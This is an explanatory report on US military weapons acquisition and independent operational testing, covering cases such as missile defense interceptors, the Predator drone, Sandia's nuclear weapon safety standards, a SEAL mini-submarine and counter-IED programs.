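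Complaints of this kind led to two reviews in 2011. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had a team investigate whether testers imposed needless requirements, cost and delay. J. Michael Gilmore, who directed the Pentagon test office, reviewed programs that had fallen behind schedule, alongside the official in charge of developmental testing. Carter and Gilmore signed the resulting memo, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011). In *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*, Gilmore called the two assessments independent. They were independent of each other, but Gilmore's office was judging itself. Carter's team found "no significant evidence" that testers typically caused unplanned requirements, cost or delay. Its finding is more credible because Carter supervised the people who were complaining.

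Gilmore's office widened its review later in 2011. DOT&E (2014) then covered 115 programs that were delayed by at least six months. The table shows how many had each kind of trouble. Many had both kinds, and most were also delayed by other causes, such as manufacturing or funding.

| Review by the Pentagon test office | Programs studied | Trouble running a test | Faults that tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
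| June 2011 | 40 | 7 | 37 |
| Annual report for fiscal 2011 | 67 | 8 | 56 |
| 2014 update | 115 | 26 | The most common cause |

In the 67-program review, only one program was delayed solely because of a test. The Army had deployed the unit that was supposed to test a battlefield communications network, which postponed the test by a year. DOT&E found that developmental tests exposed performance problems in 47 programs and operational tests in 35. In total, 56 programs had problems in at least one kind of test, so nine had them only in the operational test. Supporters of outside testing can cite those nine programs, while the other 47 favor earlier testing.

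The direct cost of operational testing was small. In a review of 78 programs, DOT&E put it at an average of 0.65 percent of the cost of acquiring the weapon, and only seven programs spent more than 1.5 percent. But programs pay for it near the end of development, when they have little money left, and it can be a large share of that year's budget. This helps explain why managers feel the cost so strongly.

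POGO reported that the House Armed Services Committee asked GAO to study how operational testing "may unnecessarily increase schedule and cost". GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) gave that concern little support. The Pentagon's operational testing office oversaw 454 programs in fiscal 2010 to 2014, and the services named 42 that they believed had significant disputes with it. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site, the auditors found that many of the disputes ended, or would probably end, in the office's favor with limited effects on cost and schedule. The services had good reason to name their worst cases, so 42 is unlikely to be a serious undercount.

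The complaint could still be valid despite the reviews. They measured delay against a schedule that already included the planned tests, so the gun truck's original four months would not count as a delay, even though soldiers would have to wait through them. The reviews also treated every problem found in testing as a fault in the weapon. If the testers used an outdated standard, as Marcus Jones says they did with the explosive CL-20, the standard caused the delay.

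DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018) marks each cause of a delay as present or absent, but does not show how much time each one added. It marks five causes, including trouble running tests, for the THAAD missile-defense system, whose transfer to the Army came ten years late. The share of programs with trouble running tests rose from 12 percent of the 67 programs to 23 percent of the 115, but the office chose the two groups differently, so this may not be a trend.

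Even so, the evidence is fairly strong that running outside tests seldom delays a weapon by much. Finding faults late does cause long delays, and Gilmore agreed on this with people who want testers inside the program. He argued that earlier and more thorough testing would have revealed problems while they were cheap to fix, or let officials cancel bad programs sooner. The Army had spent over $1 billion a year since 1996 on programs it later cancelled, not counting its largest, the Future Combat System.

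### Why a simple comparison of homes misleads

Counting the faults in weapons from each kind of organization is not a reliable way to tell which did best, because officials do not assign weapons at random. They often send a weapon to an unusual organization because troops need it urgently, because it uses unfamiliar technology or because a powerful sponsor wants to spare it the usual scrutiny. Such weapons would probably have more faults wherever officials placed them.

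Suppose 100 programs are in ordinary program offices with outside testers, and another 100 are in a special office that does its own testing. A non-urgent program has a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous fault, while an urgent one has a four-in-ten chance, whichever office runs it. The outside testers find three-quarters of the faults, and the special office's testers find half.

| | Ordinary offices, outside testers | Special office, own testers |
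|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 80 | 0 |
| Urgent programs | 20 | 100 |
| Programs with a dangerous fault | 16 | 40 |
| Faults that the testers find | 12 | 20 |
| Faults that reach the troops | 4 | 20 |

The special office has worse testers, even though they find more faults. Five times as many faults reach the troops from the special office, but that exaggerates the difference in testing, because outside testers would also have missed ten of its 40 faults. Of the 16 extra faults that reach the troops, ten are due to weaker testing and six to the kind of program the office receives.

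Real comparisons are harder because nobody knows how many faults the testers missed until something goes wrong. Urgency also changes the testing. The Defense Science Board found that the Army's rapid fielding projects cut test time by dropping or limiting trials in cold and tropical conditions, while testing ran up to 24 hours a day, six days a week. In fiscal 2011, DOT&E sent Congress four reports on systems that the services had committed to combat before the main operational test, including a Navy drone helicopter and a torpedo.

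Political protection can distort the record in either direction. A manager who expects bad results has the most to gain from moving a program to an organization with lighter rules, which would make that organization look worse than it is. But once there, the program may face so few tests that its faults are never recorded, which would make the organization look better.

Some comparisons avoid part of the problem. In five of GAO's 13 cases, as with the Sergeant York, the service and the Pentagon test office judged the same weapon from largely the same trials, so differences between weapons cannot explain why they disagreed. Body armor allows a comparison of similar products before and after the testers changed. But each method covers few weapons, and auditors tend to study weapons that have already drawn complaints.

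## When research agencies field weapons

A research agency usually passes an invention on to a military service before troops depend on it. The Missile Defense Agency instead kept its largest weapon after putting it on alert. The Predator drone flew over Bosnia while it was still a technology demonstration, five years before its operational test. Sandia National Laboratories designs the parts that arm and fire American nuclear weapons. The military already held the older weapons, and Sandia's engineers spent about two decades trying to get them fixed or retired.

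All three organizations worked on urgent or unprecedented weapons, so some of their troubles would probably have arisen anywhere.

### How the Missile Defense Agency left the usual rules

The agency's main weapon, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is meant to protect the United States from a few long-range missiles launched by a country such as North Korea. Satellites detect the launch and radars track the warhead. A rocket lifts off from a silo in Alaska or California and releases a kill vehicle, a 55-kilogram device that steers itself into the warhead above the atmosphere. The two can meet at 10 kilometers per second, and the collision alone is supposed to destroy the warhead. The defenders have about half an hour to do all this, and balloons or other decoys may accompany the warhead.

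In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld turned an existing missile defense office into the Missile Defense Agency and freed it from most of the rules for major weapons. The agency could now write its own requirements, judge its own progress, and start or cancel programs without outside review, and it no longer had to send the usual reports on cost and schedule. Rumsfeld also told it to "use prototype and test assets to provide early capability", so it could put equipment into service without completing operational tests. *Shielded from Oversight* (Grego, Lewis and Wright 2016) traces much of the system's later trouble to these exemptions. Its authors wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the program, but relied heavily on government data.

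The exemptions also kept the testing law from applying to the agency, because a weapon that stays in research and development never reaches the full-rate production decision. The agency's director told the Senate in 2016 that the agency had paid for everything, including the fielded interceptors, with research money between 2005 and 2010. The Pentagon also treated all its missile defenses as one program. Grego and colleagues read the rules to mean that the whole program would have to be ready for production before normal oversight returned, and the agency kept adding to the program.

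Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, defended the change as relief from intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002). Officials also argued that nobody could make meaningful cost estimates for something so experimental. Senator Jack Reed suspected that the purpose was "as much to avoid scrutiny" as to keep secrets from enemies. Both explanations could be true, because the paperwork was a burden but was also how outsiders learned that a program was in trouble.

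### Interceptors in silos before they had hit anything

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin deploying the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system in 2004. By then, prototypes had destroyed their targets in five of eight attempts. The Missile Defense Agency met the deadline with the CE-I, the first version of the system's kill vehicle. GAO reported that the agency had placed ten interceptors in silos by December 2005, half the number it had planned. The agency first flew a CE-I interceptor that month.

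The CE-I's first intercept test was on September 1, 2006. The agency called it a success, but years later the public learned that the interceptor had struck only a glancing blow, according to *The Real Reasons for the GMD Testing Delays and Problems* (2013), an article on the specialist blog Mostly Missile Defense. Grego and colleagues count the test as a failure because the warhead survived. The agency eventually deployed 24 of these interceptors.

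In the rush, the builders had used parts that manufacturers would not keep making, so the agency started on a second version, the CE-II, about a year after the first interceptor went into its silo. The CE-II was supposed to be an update, but the new parts changed how the interceptor performed. The agency again built and tested at the same time. The CE-II missed its target in January 2010 because of a quality-control fault and again that December because of a design fault, according to Inside Defense.

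By then the agency had taken delivery of 12 CE-II interceptors and used two in the failed tests. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) estimated that fixing the other ten would cost about $180 million. The expected cost of the flight tests needed to confirm the design had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. Commanders waited years for the information they needed to decide whether to count the new interceptors as operational. The CE-II first hit a target in June 2014.

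| Period | Intercept attempts | Targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, before the order to deploy (1999–2002) | 8 | 5 |
| After the order (December 2004 to June 2014) | 9 | 3 |
| Later tests (2017, 2019 and 2023) | 3 | 3 |

The table uses the stricter count by Grego and colleagues up to 2014. The total of 11 out of 20 is a poor guide to the result of the next test, because the agency changed the interceptors and the targets between tests. The recent tests were also harder than the early ones. The 2017 interceptor was the first to destroy a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one such target (Wasserbly, *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*). Janes reported that an interceptor with an upgraded booster hit an intermediate-range target in December 2023. The agency did not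 attempt a homeland intercept in fiscal 2025.

Critics complain that the agency scripted its tests, so crews knew the timing in advance and never faced a tumbling warhead or a convincing decoy. After the 2017 test, the agency's director, Vice Admiral James Syring, insisted that it had been realistic and had copied a threat that worried him, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still has a similar complaint. It wrote in its fiscal 2025 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability and not for operational realism.

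### What the outside testers could demand

Under Rumsfeld's memo, the Pentagon test office did not oversee many of the agency's tests. POGO complained in *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* that the office's director also lacked complete access to the test documents. Congress and the Pentagon later restored some of that oversight, and the director began reviewing the whole test program every year.

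DOT&E lists 22 missile defense test events in fiscal 2025, some of which the services ran. It approved the plans for 11 and had no authority or need to approve ten others. Its staff watched only five.

The office can also reject the agency's master test plan, and it did so in December 2024 because the agency had not set aside enough resources for future flight tests. The agency kept testing. In fiscal 2025 it received the money to replace one of the ships that track test flights and part of the money for a second. DOT&E wrote that this resolved one of its main reasons for rejecting the plan. The timing suggests the rejection helped the agency get the money, though the agency may have wanted the ships anyway.

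The testers have had less success with computer models, which are especially important here because nobody can afford enough flight tests. In 2009 the Pentagon's testers and the command that used the system identified 39 shortcomings in the agency's models. By GAO's 2012 review, 17 still had no technical solution, and the agency had collected 15 percent of the critical test data the models needed. In fiscal 2024 the agency stopped funding a simulation of the complete system. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess how well the system works without it. The complete system also hasn't been rigorously tested against cyberattack under realistic conditions.

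Other officials could warn the agency but not overrule it. In 2015 it began developing a replacement kill vehicle and took charge of the design. The Pentagon's cost and program analysts recommended developing alternatives for the riskiest parts until the main design had proved itself. The agency declined because this would take longer. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020), experts inside and outside the program warned of performance problems, and the agency chose components with known risks. The Pentagon cancelled the project in August 2019. The agency replied that it had actively managed the risks until it was clear that the contractor could not overcome them.

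After the cancellation, the Pentagon took away the agency director's power to decide whether a major missile defense program may move to its next phase. An under secretary has made that decision since 2020. In *Missile Defense* (2021), GAO welcomed this change and new requirements for independent cost estimates. In June 2026 the agency was still revising its internal rules to match.

### The agency's defense

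The Missile Defense Agency's best argument is that the country had no defense against long-range missiles in 2002, and even a poor one might stop a single North Korean warhead. The agency delivered that limited defense on time. Under the normal rules, soldiers could not have had any interceptors in 2004. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, could not quantify the system's effectiveness for more than a decade, but now credits it with a demonstrated ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

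The argument works only if leaders know how far to trust the weapon. A president who trusted interceptors that had never hit a target might take a risk with North Korea that he would otherwise avoid. Grego and colleagues make this point and accuse officials of exaggerating what the system could do. The argument also fits the first few interceptors better than the later ones. Once some were in their silos, the emergency was less acute, yet the agency repeated the method with the CE-II. After the Secretary of Defense ordered 14 more interceptors by the end of 2017, GAO found that the agency had put producing new interceptors ahead of repairing existing ones.

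The next interceptor may turn out differently. Lockheed Martin is building it and is about 18 months late because of trouble with a rocket motor. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the interceptor has passed two important tests before its design review. The auditors had been asking the program to accept delays before production. But GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found that the agency was testing the new interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it.

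### Golden Dome

The Trump administration's Golden Dome is a far larger project, a shield of sensors and weapons on the ground, at sea and in space that is supposed to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Many of its parts will come from the Missile Defense Agency and the services. General Michael Guetlein runs it as a "direct reporting program manager", a post outside the services' usual acquisition chains. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in April, a senator said Guetlein had received "extraordinary authorities".

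Guetlein's office ran its first two large tests by August 2026, one of them at White Sands Missile Range in June. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), they checked command software and new links between sensors and weapons. The office invited companies to watch, including some without contracts. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the office wanted to find out where the system fails and planned bigger tests over the next year. This is good developmental practice and resembles what the Defense Science Board wanted from the hypersonic programs, but it is not operational testing.

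Outsiders have little to measure Golden Dome's results against. Lawmakers still lacked a cost, a schedule, performance measures and a final design when they wrote the fiscal 2026 defense spending bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*. The official cost estimate has since reached $180 billion, and some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion. Guetlein warned in August 2026 that the program would largely freeze unless Congress passed another large spending package, Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) reported.

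Parts of the Golden Dome plan may not be feasible. Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief in the first Trump administration, put the chance that interceptors in space could hit missiles during launch at under one percent. Senator Mark Kelly asked Hegseth whether he had cut the Pentagon test office because it planned to oversee Golden Dome. Hegseth answered that "the concerns were not specific to Golden Dome" and blamed years of delay, according to Defense Daily. GAO reported in June 2026 that the cuts had limited how widely and deeply the office can oversee weapons.

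### The Predator

The Predator began as an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In these demonstrations, Pentagon technology officials lend fairly mature equipment to a military command, which uses it to judge its military value. The aircraft first flew in 1994. Commanders sent it to monitor the war in Bosnia in 1995, and the Pentagon gave it to the Air Force in 1996.

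The transfer led to a proper operational test, but very late. DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, from its report for fiscal 1998, gave the summer of 1999 as the date for full-rate production. The operational test took place in October 2000, after that date and after the drone had flown over Kosovo. Captain Scott Swanson, a test pilot in the Air Force's project office, counted four successful combat deployments by 2001 and told FlightGlobal that the drone offered "great capability to commanders in the field".

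Thomas Christie, the new director of the Pentagon test office, disagreed. In the fall of 2001 he reported that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". The drone located targets poorly, its communications were unreliable, and rain interfered with its missions. CounterPunch's *Flying Blind* (2001) adds that he thought it too slow and low-flying to survive air defenses, and unable to do its job at night. Many of these flaws were old. Crews had learned to work around them, for example by flying only in perfect weather, according to AccessWDUN, a local news site.

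The war in Afghanistan started at almost the same time, and the Predator soon became one of the most useful aircraft in it. The drone was built to send back video, but engineers had fitted it with a better sensor and Hellfire missiles, so it could also attack what it saw. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* notes that the missiles were designed for helicopters.

The Air Force had lost about 20 Predators since the program began, according to *The Little Predator That Could*, which appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine soon after the test report. The program had planned 12 systems, normally of four aircraft each, so the losses equaled about two-fifths of the planned 48 aircraft. The Air Force also bought replacements, so it lost a smaller share of all the Predators it bought. These figures do not give the loss rate per flight hour, the usual measure of an aircraft's safety.

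An Air Force official said that most of the 20 lost Predators went down over enemy territory, but ice or engine failure could have caused some of those losses. CounterPunch reported that only five were believed shot down. The financial loss was also smaller than critics claimed. CounterPunch valued each Predator at $25 million and concluded that crashes in testing alone had wasted hundreds of millions. DOT&E called the aircraft "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and put the price of each at under $3.5 million, so all 20 would have cost less than $70 million.

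Christie's testers were right about most of the faults they could measure. The high losses fit their warning about survivability. The new sensor dealt with part of the targeting problem, because a crew that guides its own missile with a laser does not need to give another aircraft exact coordinates.

But the testers had judged the unarmed version against the Air Force's written requirements, which did not include a comparison with having nothing overhead. The Predator could stay up for 24 hours, and no pilot could be killed or captured flying it. Afghanistan also had few air defenses, so the Predator's vulnerability to them, which would have been its greatest weakness against a strong enemy, mattered little there.

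The historian Eliot Cohen argued in 2002 that the verdict came from the Pentagon's extraordinarily high standards. This is a little unfair to Christie, who had acknowledged the drone's military value in the same report. The test would have been more useful with a baseline for comparison, as in the Longbow Apache trials. Christie drew the opposite lesson from the war, writing in DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* that events since September 11 had confirmed the importance of fielding effective and suitable weapons.

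### Sandia and accidental nuclear explosions

A single accident with the weapons Sandia's engineers worked on could kill more people than most wars. A 1957 Sandia study tried to define an acceptable risk, suggesting that accidental explosions should kill no more Americans per year, on average, than natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes do. Hellman explains this standard, without endorsing it, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*.

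Over the next decade, officials used limits between one in a million and one in 20,000. They rarely made clear whether the limit applied to one weapon or a whole type, or to a year or a lifetime. With about 30,000 weapons in the stockpile, the country could have expected one or two accidental nuclear explosions if a limit of one in 20,000 had applied to each weapon over its life.

Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Both times the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. In March 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and use, and no more than one in a million in an abnormal event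 such as a fire or plane crash.

If 30,000 weapons in normal conditions just met Walske's limit, the chance that any of them would ever explode by accident would be about one in 33,000. A hundred crashes or fires, each involving one weapon at the limit, would add about one chance in 10,000.

Between 1968 and 1972, Sandia's engineers developed a design whose safety rests on simple physical principles, because they could not confirm very small accident risks by burning a million bombs. They sealed the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A strong switch in the barrier closes only when it receives a distinctive signal that lightning or a damaged cable is very unlikely to produce. Another component inside the barrier fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can destroy the barrier. Engineers can test each part separately.

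The standard guided the design of new weapons, but thousands of old ones stayed in service, some of them aboard bombers kept ready to take off. Sandia's engineers pressed the military to modify or retire them. The services had reason to resist, because modifications took money from new weapons and took bombs out of use, and commanders worried that another safety device might stop a weapon from working in a war. In the 1980s the Navy chose a more sensitive explosive for its new Trident warhead because the safer kind was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

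The military did not take the last of the substandard older weapons off quick-reaction alert until 1990, 18 years after Sandia had a solution. That year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review nuclear weapon safety. Sidney Drell led the panel, with John Foster, a former director of a weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. They report in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990) that concern about several weapons had already led the government to remove one type of missile from alert bombers, at least temporarily.

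According to *Nuclear weapon safety*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the panel found that the military would have to modify or retire most of the stockpile to meet the safety criteria. The government lacked the data to judge the safety of some weapons. The panel recommended fitting Sandia's safety design to every weapon in the stockpile. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group, a nuclear watchdog organization, considered the panel's concerns mostly resolved, largely because the government had retired the weapons in question. The end of the Cold War made retiring them much easier than it would have been in 1980.

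Sandia shows that a research organization can care about more than whether a thing works, but it could not make the military act on a standard that the Pentagon itself had set. A Navy engineer with a warrant could keep an uncertified submarine in port. Sandia's engineers had comparable knowledge but lacked that kind of power over a bomb already on an aircraft.

### Blame and hand-overs

Sandia and the services wanted different things partly because they would have been held responsible for different failures. After an accidental nuclear explosion in peacetime, investigators would have examined the warhead's switches, which Sandia had designed, whereas the services would have faced the consequences if a bomb failed to explode in a war.

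The Missile Defense Agency faces much less of either pressure. Its most important failure, an interceptor missing a real warhead, would come to light only during an attack. A miss in a test embarrasses the agency, but after the CE-II failures it got more time and a larger test budget. The Predator's losses were visible at once, but each time the Air Force lost only a cheap aircraft with no crew aboard, so commanders could reasonably tolerate a loss rate that would have grounded a manned aircraft.

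A hand-over can make up for some of this, because the organization that receives a weapon inherits its faults. For example, in late 2021 the Missile Defense Agency fielded a large radar in Alaska, although nobody had verified that it could trigger the homeland interceptors. The Space Force was due to take over the radar, but would accept it only if it met the service's requirements. In June 2025 the radar tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile for the first time in a live test, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long range radar tracks ICBM test target* (2025). By contrast, soldiers operate the homeland interceptors, but the agency still develops and sustains them, so no service has had to decide whether to accept them.

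The timing of a hand-over also matters. The Air Force took the Predator in 1996 and scheduled full production before the operational test, so the results came too late to shape the aircraft it was buying. With nuclear weapons, the transfer worked against safety. Once the services held the old bombs, Sandia could no longer withhold them, and no later transfer gave anyone a reason to test them against the 1968 standard. A good arrangement would need to let the receiving service refuse a weapon before production and let the designer recall it afterwards.

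Golden Dome will probably have hand-overs for some parts but not others. Its managers say they will build on the services' existing programs without disrupting them, and a service that buys a radar or an interceptor has a reason to check it. The software that connects these parts belongs to Guetlein's office. If that office builds the software, tests it and then keeps it in service, no other organization will have to formally accept it.

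## When operational commands buy for themselves

A service can refuse a weapon that a research agency hands over to it. An operational command that buys its own equipment has no such hand-over, but its commander can reject a bad weapon before paying for it, which ordinary units can rarely do. Supporters of direct buying therefore expect it to produce better equipment as well as faster deliveries.

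One argument for letting operational commands buy their own equipment is speed. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 trucks built to survive bombs buried in the road. The request stalled with staff officers in the United States, and the Pentagon did not order such trucks in large numbers until 2007. A commander with his own budget and buyers could at least have placed a small order sooner.

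Users also notice things that designers miss. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) cites program officials who said early advice from users led them to redesign the anchors on three kinds of underwater craft. Helicopter users pointed out that the engines needed a filter to keep out debris. On a gunship program, users' objections led officials to drop a threat-warning system and look for a replacement while work on the aircraft continued.

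A command in a hurry will still check that a device works, but it is more likely to skip slow tests, such as running a vehicle until something wears out. It may also do without a written test plan, a baseline for comparison, or a report by someone who has no stake in the purchase. If nobody plans to collect data in the field, the command may never learn whether the device helped.

### Special Operations Command's authority

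Congress created U.S. Special Operations Command in 1986 to prepare and equip commandos from all the services, and gave it the authority to develop and buy equipment. Its commander, a serving officer, holds that authority and is legally the head of a buying agency, whereas in the Army, Navy and Air Force a civilian secretary holds it.

The authority covers only "special operations-peculiar" items, meaning those the other forces don't need. For anything else, the command has to go through one of the services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Special Operations Command Acquisition Authorities*. For example, the Air Force might buy a transport aircraft, and the command would pay to add guns and sensors. Congress later gave Cyber Command a narrower authority of the same kind. It also gave a temporary one to Joint Forces Command, which hardly used it. GAO reported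 in 2007 that Joint Forces Command had approved no new projects since late 2005, although troops mostly liked what they had received from its earlier projects.

Special Operations Command's programs can still face outside testing, since the Pentagon test office can put them on its oversight list. But the command's policy lets officials certify equipment as effective, safe and suitable for restricted use before it has met all its requirements. Civilian supervision of the commander is also thin. An assistant secretary of defense is supposed to check that the purchases fit the budget and the command's priorities. GAO found that the office had only two positions dedicated to this work, and that the staff in them actively followed fewer than 15 percent of the command's more than 80 programs. Thirteen people have held the assistant secretary's post since 2017.

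Direct buying has not always been fast. GAO examined nine costly or closely watched programs and found that five were late, by seven months to nearly five years. Four delivered at least six months early, and eight of the nine met their cost goals.

### A small submarine for the SEALs

Navy SEALs travel underwater in an open craft, wearing scuba gear, and can arrive cold and exhausted. The Advanced SEAL Delivery System was supposed to keep them dry. It was a battery-powered submarine about 65 feet long, with a crew of two, that rode to its destination on the back of a larger submarine.

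Special Operations Command paid for it, and the command's naval branch wrote the requirements. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which also runs the SUBSAFE program, managed the contractor. So the user controlled the money and the requirements but not the daily engineering, and the two commands could each leave hard decisions to the other.

The Navy assumed that the builder could assemble the boat mostly from proven parts. In 1994 it therefore replaced the usual sequence of developmental and operational tests with one combined program, and waived the formal production decision because it planned to buy few boats. The Pentagon's inspector general reported serious problems that August and recommended closer supervision, but the official in charge of acquisition disagreed. The Navy signed a $70 million contract in September, for about 60 percent less than it had earlier estimated. GAO's *Defense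 Acquisitions* (2007) notes that the Navy's price evaluators had warned of overruns.

The two worst faults appeared only after the boat was built. Engineers had tested the silver-zinc battery in limited, unrealistic conditions, and it began to short-circuit soon after they installed it in December 2000. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), it lasted two or three recharges instead of the 20 the Navy had expected. Workers had to lift the boat out of the water and partly dismantle it to replace the battery. Nobody measured the propeller's noise until February 2002, when it proved loud enough to endanger the mission and reveal the larger submarine nearby.

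Special Operations Command responded by postponing the noise requirement until the second boat. The program also covered other expenses with money meant for a system to reduce the boat's magnetic field, which can set off mines. The command believed even a noisy boat was better than the open craft, and it was probably right. But postponing the requirement made the first boat look closer to finished than it was.

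The command did not always resist scrutiny. In early 2001 it told the Navy that costs were approaching the threshold for a major program and proposed treating the boat as one, which would have brought independent cost estimates and formal reviews. Congress had asked for an equivalent level of review in 1999. The Pentagon declined both times. It added the boat to its test office's oversight list and set up a senior review team, which met only twice.

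On June 26, 2003, the Navy accepted the boat "as is", so the contractor did not have to fix the known problems. Navy officials believed at the time that it met virtually all its requirements. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, disagreed in a report the following April, which its *Advanced SEAL Delivery System (ASDS)* summarizes. The report rated the boat better than the existing craft and effective on short missions, but unsuitable because it was so often broken or recharging. The noise also still had to be fixed.

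By the time that report came out, the boat had already broken down in service. In December 2003 its tail was severely damaged while a submarine was carrying it, and investigators blamed poor maintenance. During a test of the repairs in June 2004, a badly made part broke off and hit the propeller. The Navy fitted a new tail of titanium and composite material, but workers assembled it improperly, and the propulsion failed in an operational test in October 2005. The Pentagon cancelled plans for more boats in April 2006, so the Navy never received the second boat, which was supposed to be quiet.

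The development contract had grown about fivefold, from $70 million to more than $340 million, by the time the Navy accepted the boat. By 2007 the program had cost about $885 million, including construction, operations and crew pay. Press accounts that called this a twelvefold overrun were comparing that total with the original $70 million.

The Navy had meanwhile replaced the silver-zinc battery with a more powerful lithium-ion one. On November 9, 2008, the boat was recharging on shore at Pearl Harbor, with nobody aboard, when an explosion started a fire that burned for about six hours. The boat had been due to leave that month aboard the *Michigan*, on the larger submarine's first deployment since the Navy converted it to carry commandos. *Fire deals new setback to Navy's heralded mini-sub* (Cavas, 2008) reported that the SEALs' boat had already taken part in several classified missions.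 The Navy estimated that repairs would take 32 months and cost $237 million, $180 million more than Special Operations Command had budgeted. According to GAO, the command announced in July 2009 that it would not repair the boat.

Special Operations Command manages the replacement, the Dry Combat Submersible, itself. This program has gone better, delivering three craft and meeting its cost goal, though it ran 19 months late. Navy testers finished the main operational test in April 2023, under a plan approved by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The command declared the craft ready for missions that June without waiting for DOT&E's report, which followed in October. That report, *Dry Combat Submersible (DCS)*, calls the craft "not operationally suitable", and a year later DOT&E still rated it below the threshold for some missions. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the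 shortfall is minor or endangers the crew.

### Two answers to roadside bombs

Improvised explosive devices (homemade bombs) were the greatest threat to American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon's response included an organization that could pay for almost anything and a single type of vehicle.

The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization began work in January 2006. It existed to meet operational commands' urgent requests, though it was not a command itself, and it reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense instead of going through the Pentagon's usual reviewers. Its director could approve projects of up to $25 million, and the money then went to a military service, which managed the project. The organization received over $18 billion between fiscal 2006 and 2011, according to a GAO text that DefenceTalk republished.

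In 2010, GAO reviewed 56 of the organization's most expensive projects. The organization had kept 26 of them out of its approval process by classifying them as overhead. One of these was a radar that it planned to send to the field within months and had already spent about $67 million on. Of the other 30 projects, 22 had missed required steps, and in 13 cases the organization had released money without the outside review or the Deputy Secretary's approval that large projects needed. Officials could not find the files for five.

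These paperwork failures mattered because the records were also supposed to show what worked, though soldiers facing bombs might reasonably care more about getting the device. Officials admitted that in the rush they did not always design projects to allow data collection, and that units in combat had other priorities.

Data did exist for one project in Iraq. At a general's request, researchers compared bomb incidents before and after the project began and found that incidents had risen in the areas that used it. The project may not have caused the increase, since the fighting there may have worsened for other reasons. But officials told GAO that they had not analyzed the figures because the figures would not demonstrate effectiveness.

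The organization also weakened its internal oversight of testing. In 2008 it had set up a division to oversee projects, separate from the staff who developed them. When the division began looking closely at how the organization tested devices before sending them out, managers objected that the testers already monitored themselves, and in May 2009 they removed testing from the division's remit. A later internal audit found the testers' self-monitoring inadequate.

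By August 2014 the organization had corrected the weakness in its controls, and its own data showed better results and faster delivery, according to GAO. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) describes a later audit of 95 projects, worth $1.6 billion, that the organization had approved for more funding or ended between 2012 and 2015. It had decided on eight of them, worth $112.5 million, without a proper assessment. Its record probably did improve, though GAO had deliberately picked the most expensive projects and the two audits checked different things. One device in the later period still went to the Army unproven. The Washington Free Beacon reported that the device, a piece of communication software, had cost $6.1 million to develop and that the Army spent another $10.9 million on it before deciding it was not worth the cost.

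Marine Corps Systems Command, an acquisition command and so a more conventional buyer, ran the mine-resistant vehicle program for all the services. In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made it the Pentagon's highest purchasing priority. The vehicles sit high off the ground on V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below. The command ordered designs from several companies and kept ordering while the tests continued. At the Army's Aberdeen Test Center, engineers set off explosives under the vehicles and measured the effects on dummies inside. The command stopped buying designs that did badly. When a test or a unit exposed a fault in a remaining design, factories changed the vehicles still in production, and mechanics refitted those in the field.

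The Pentagon eventually bought more than 27,000 of these vehicles. It had spent $22.7 billion on them by 2009, according to GAO, and about $40 billion by 2011, more than twice what the counter-bomb organization had received.

The most serious faults that emerged after fielding involved driving the vehicles more than their protection against blast. The vehicles were tall and very heavy, and some rolled over when a roadside or canal bank gave way. Others snagged low electric wires. Many were too clumsy for the mountain tracks of Afghanistan, so in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter all-terrain version. Longer driving trials on bad ground could have revealed much of this earlier, but bombs were killing far more soldiers than rollovers were, so sending the vehicles before running such trials was defensible.

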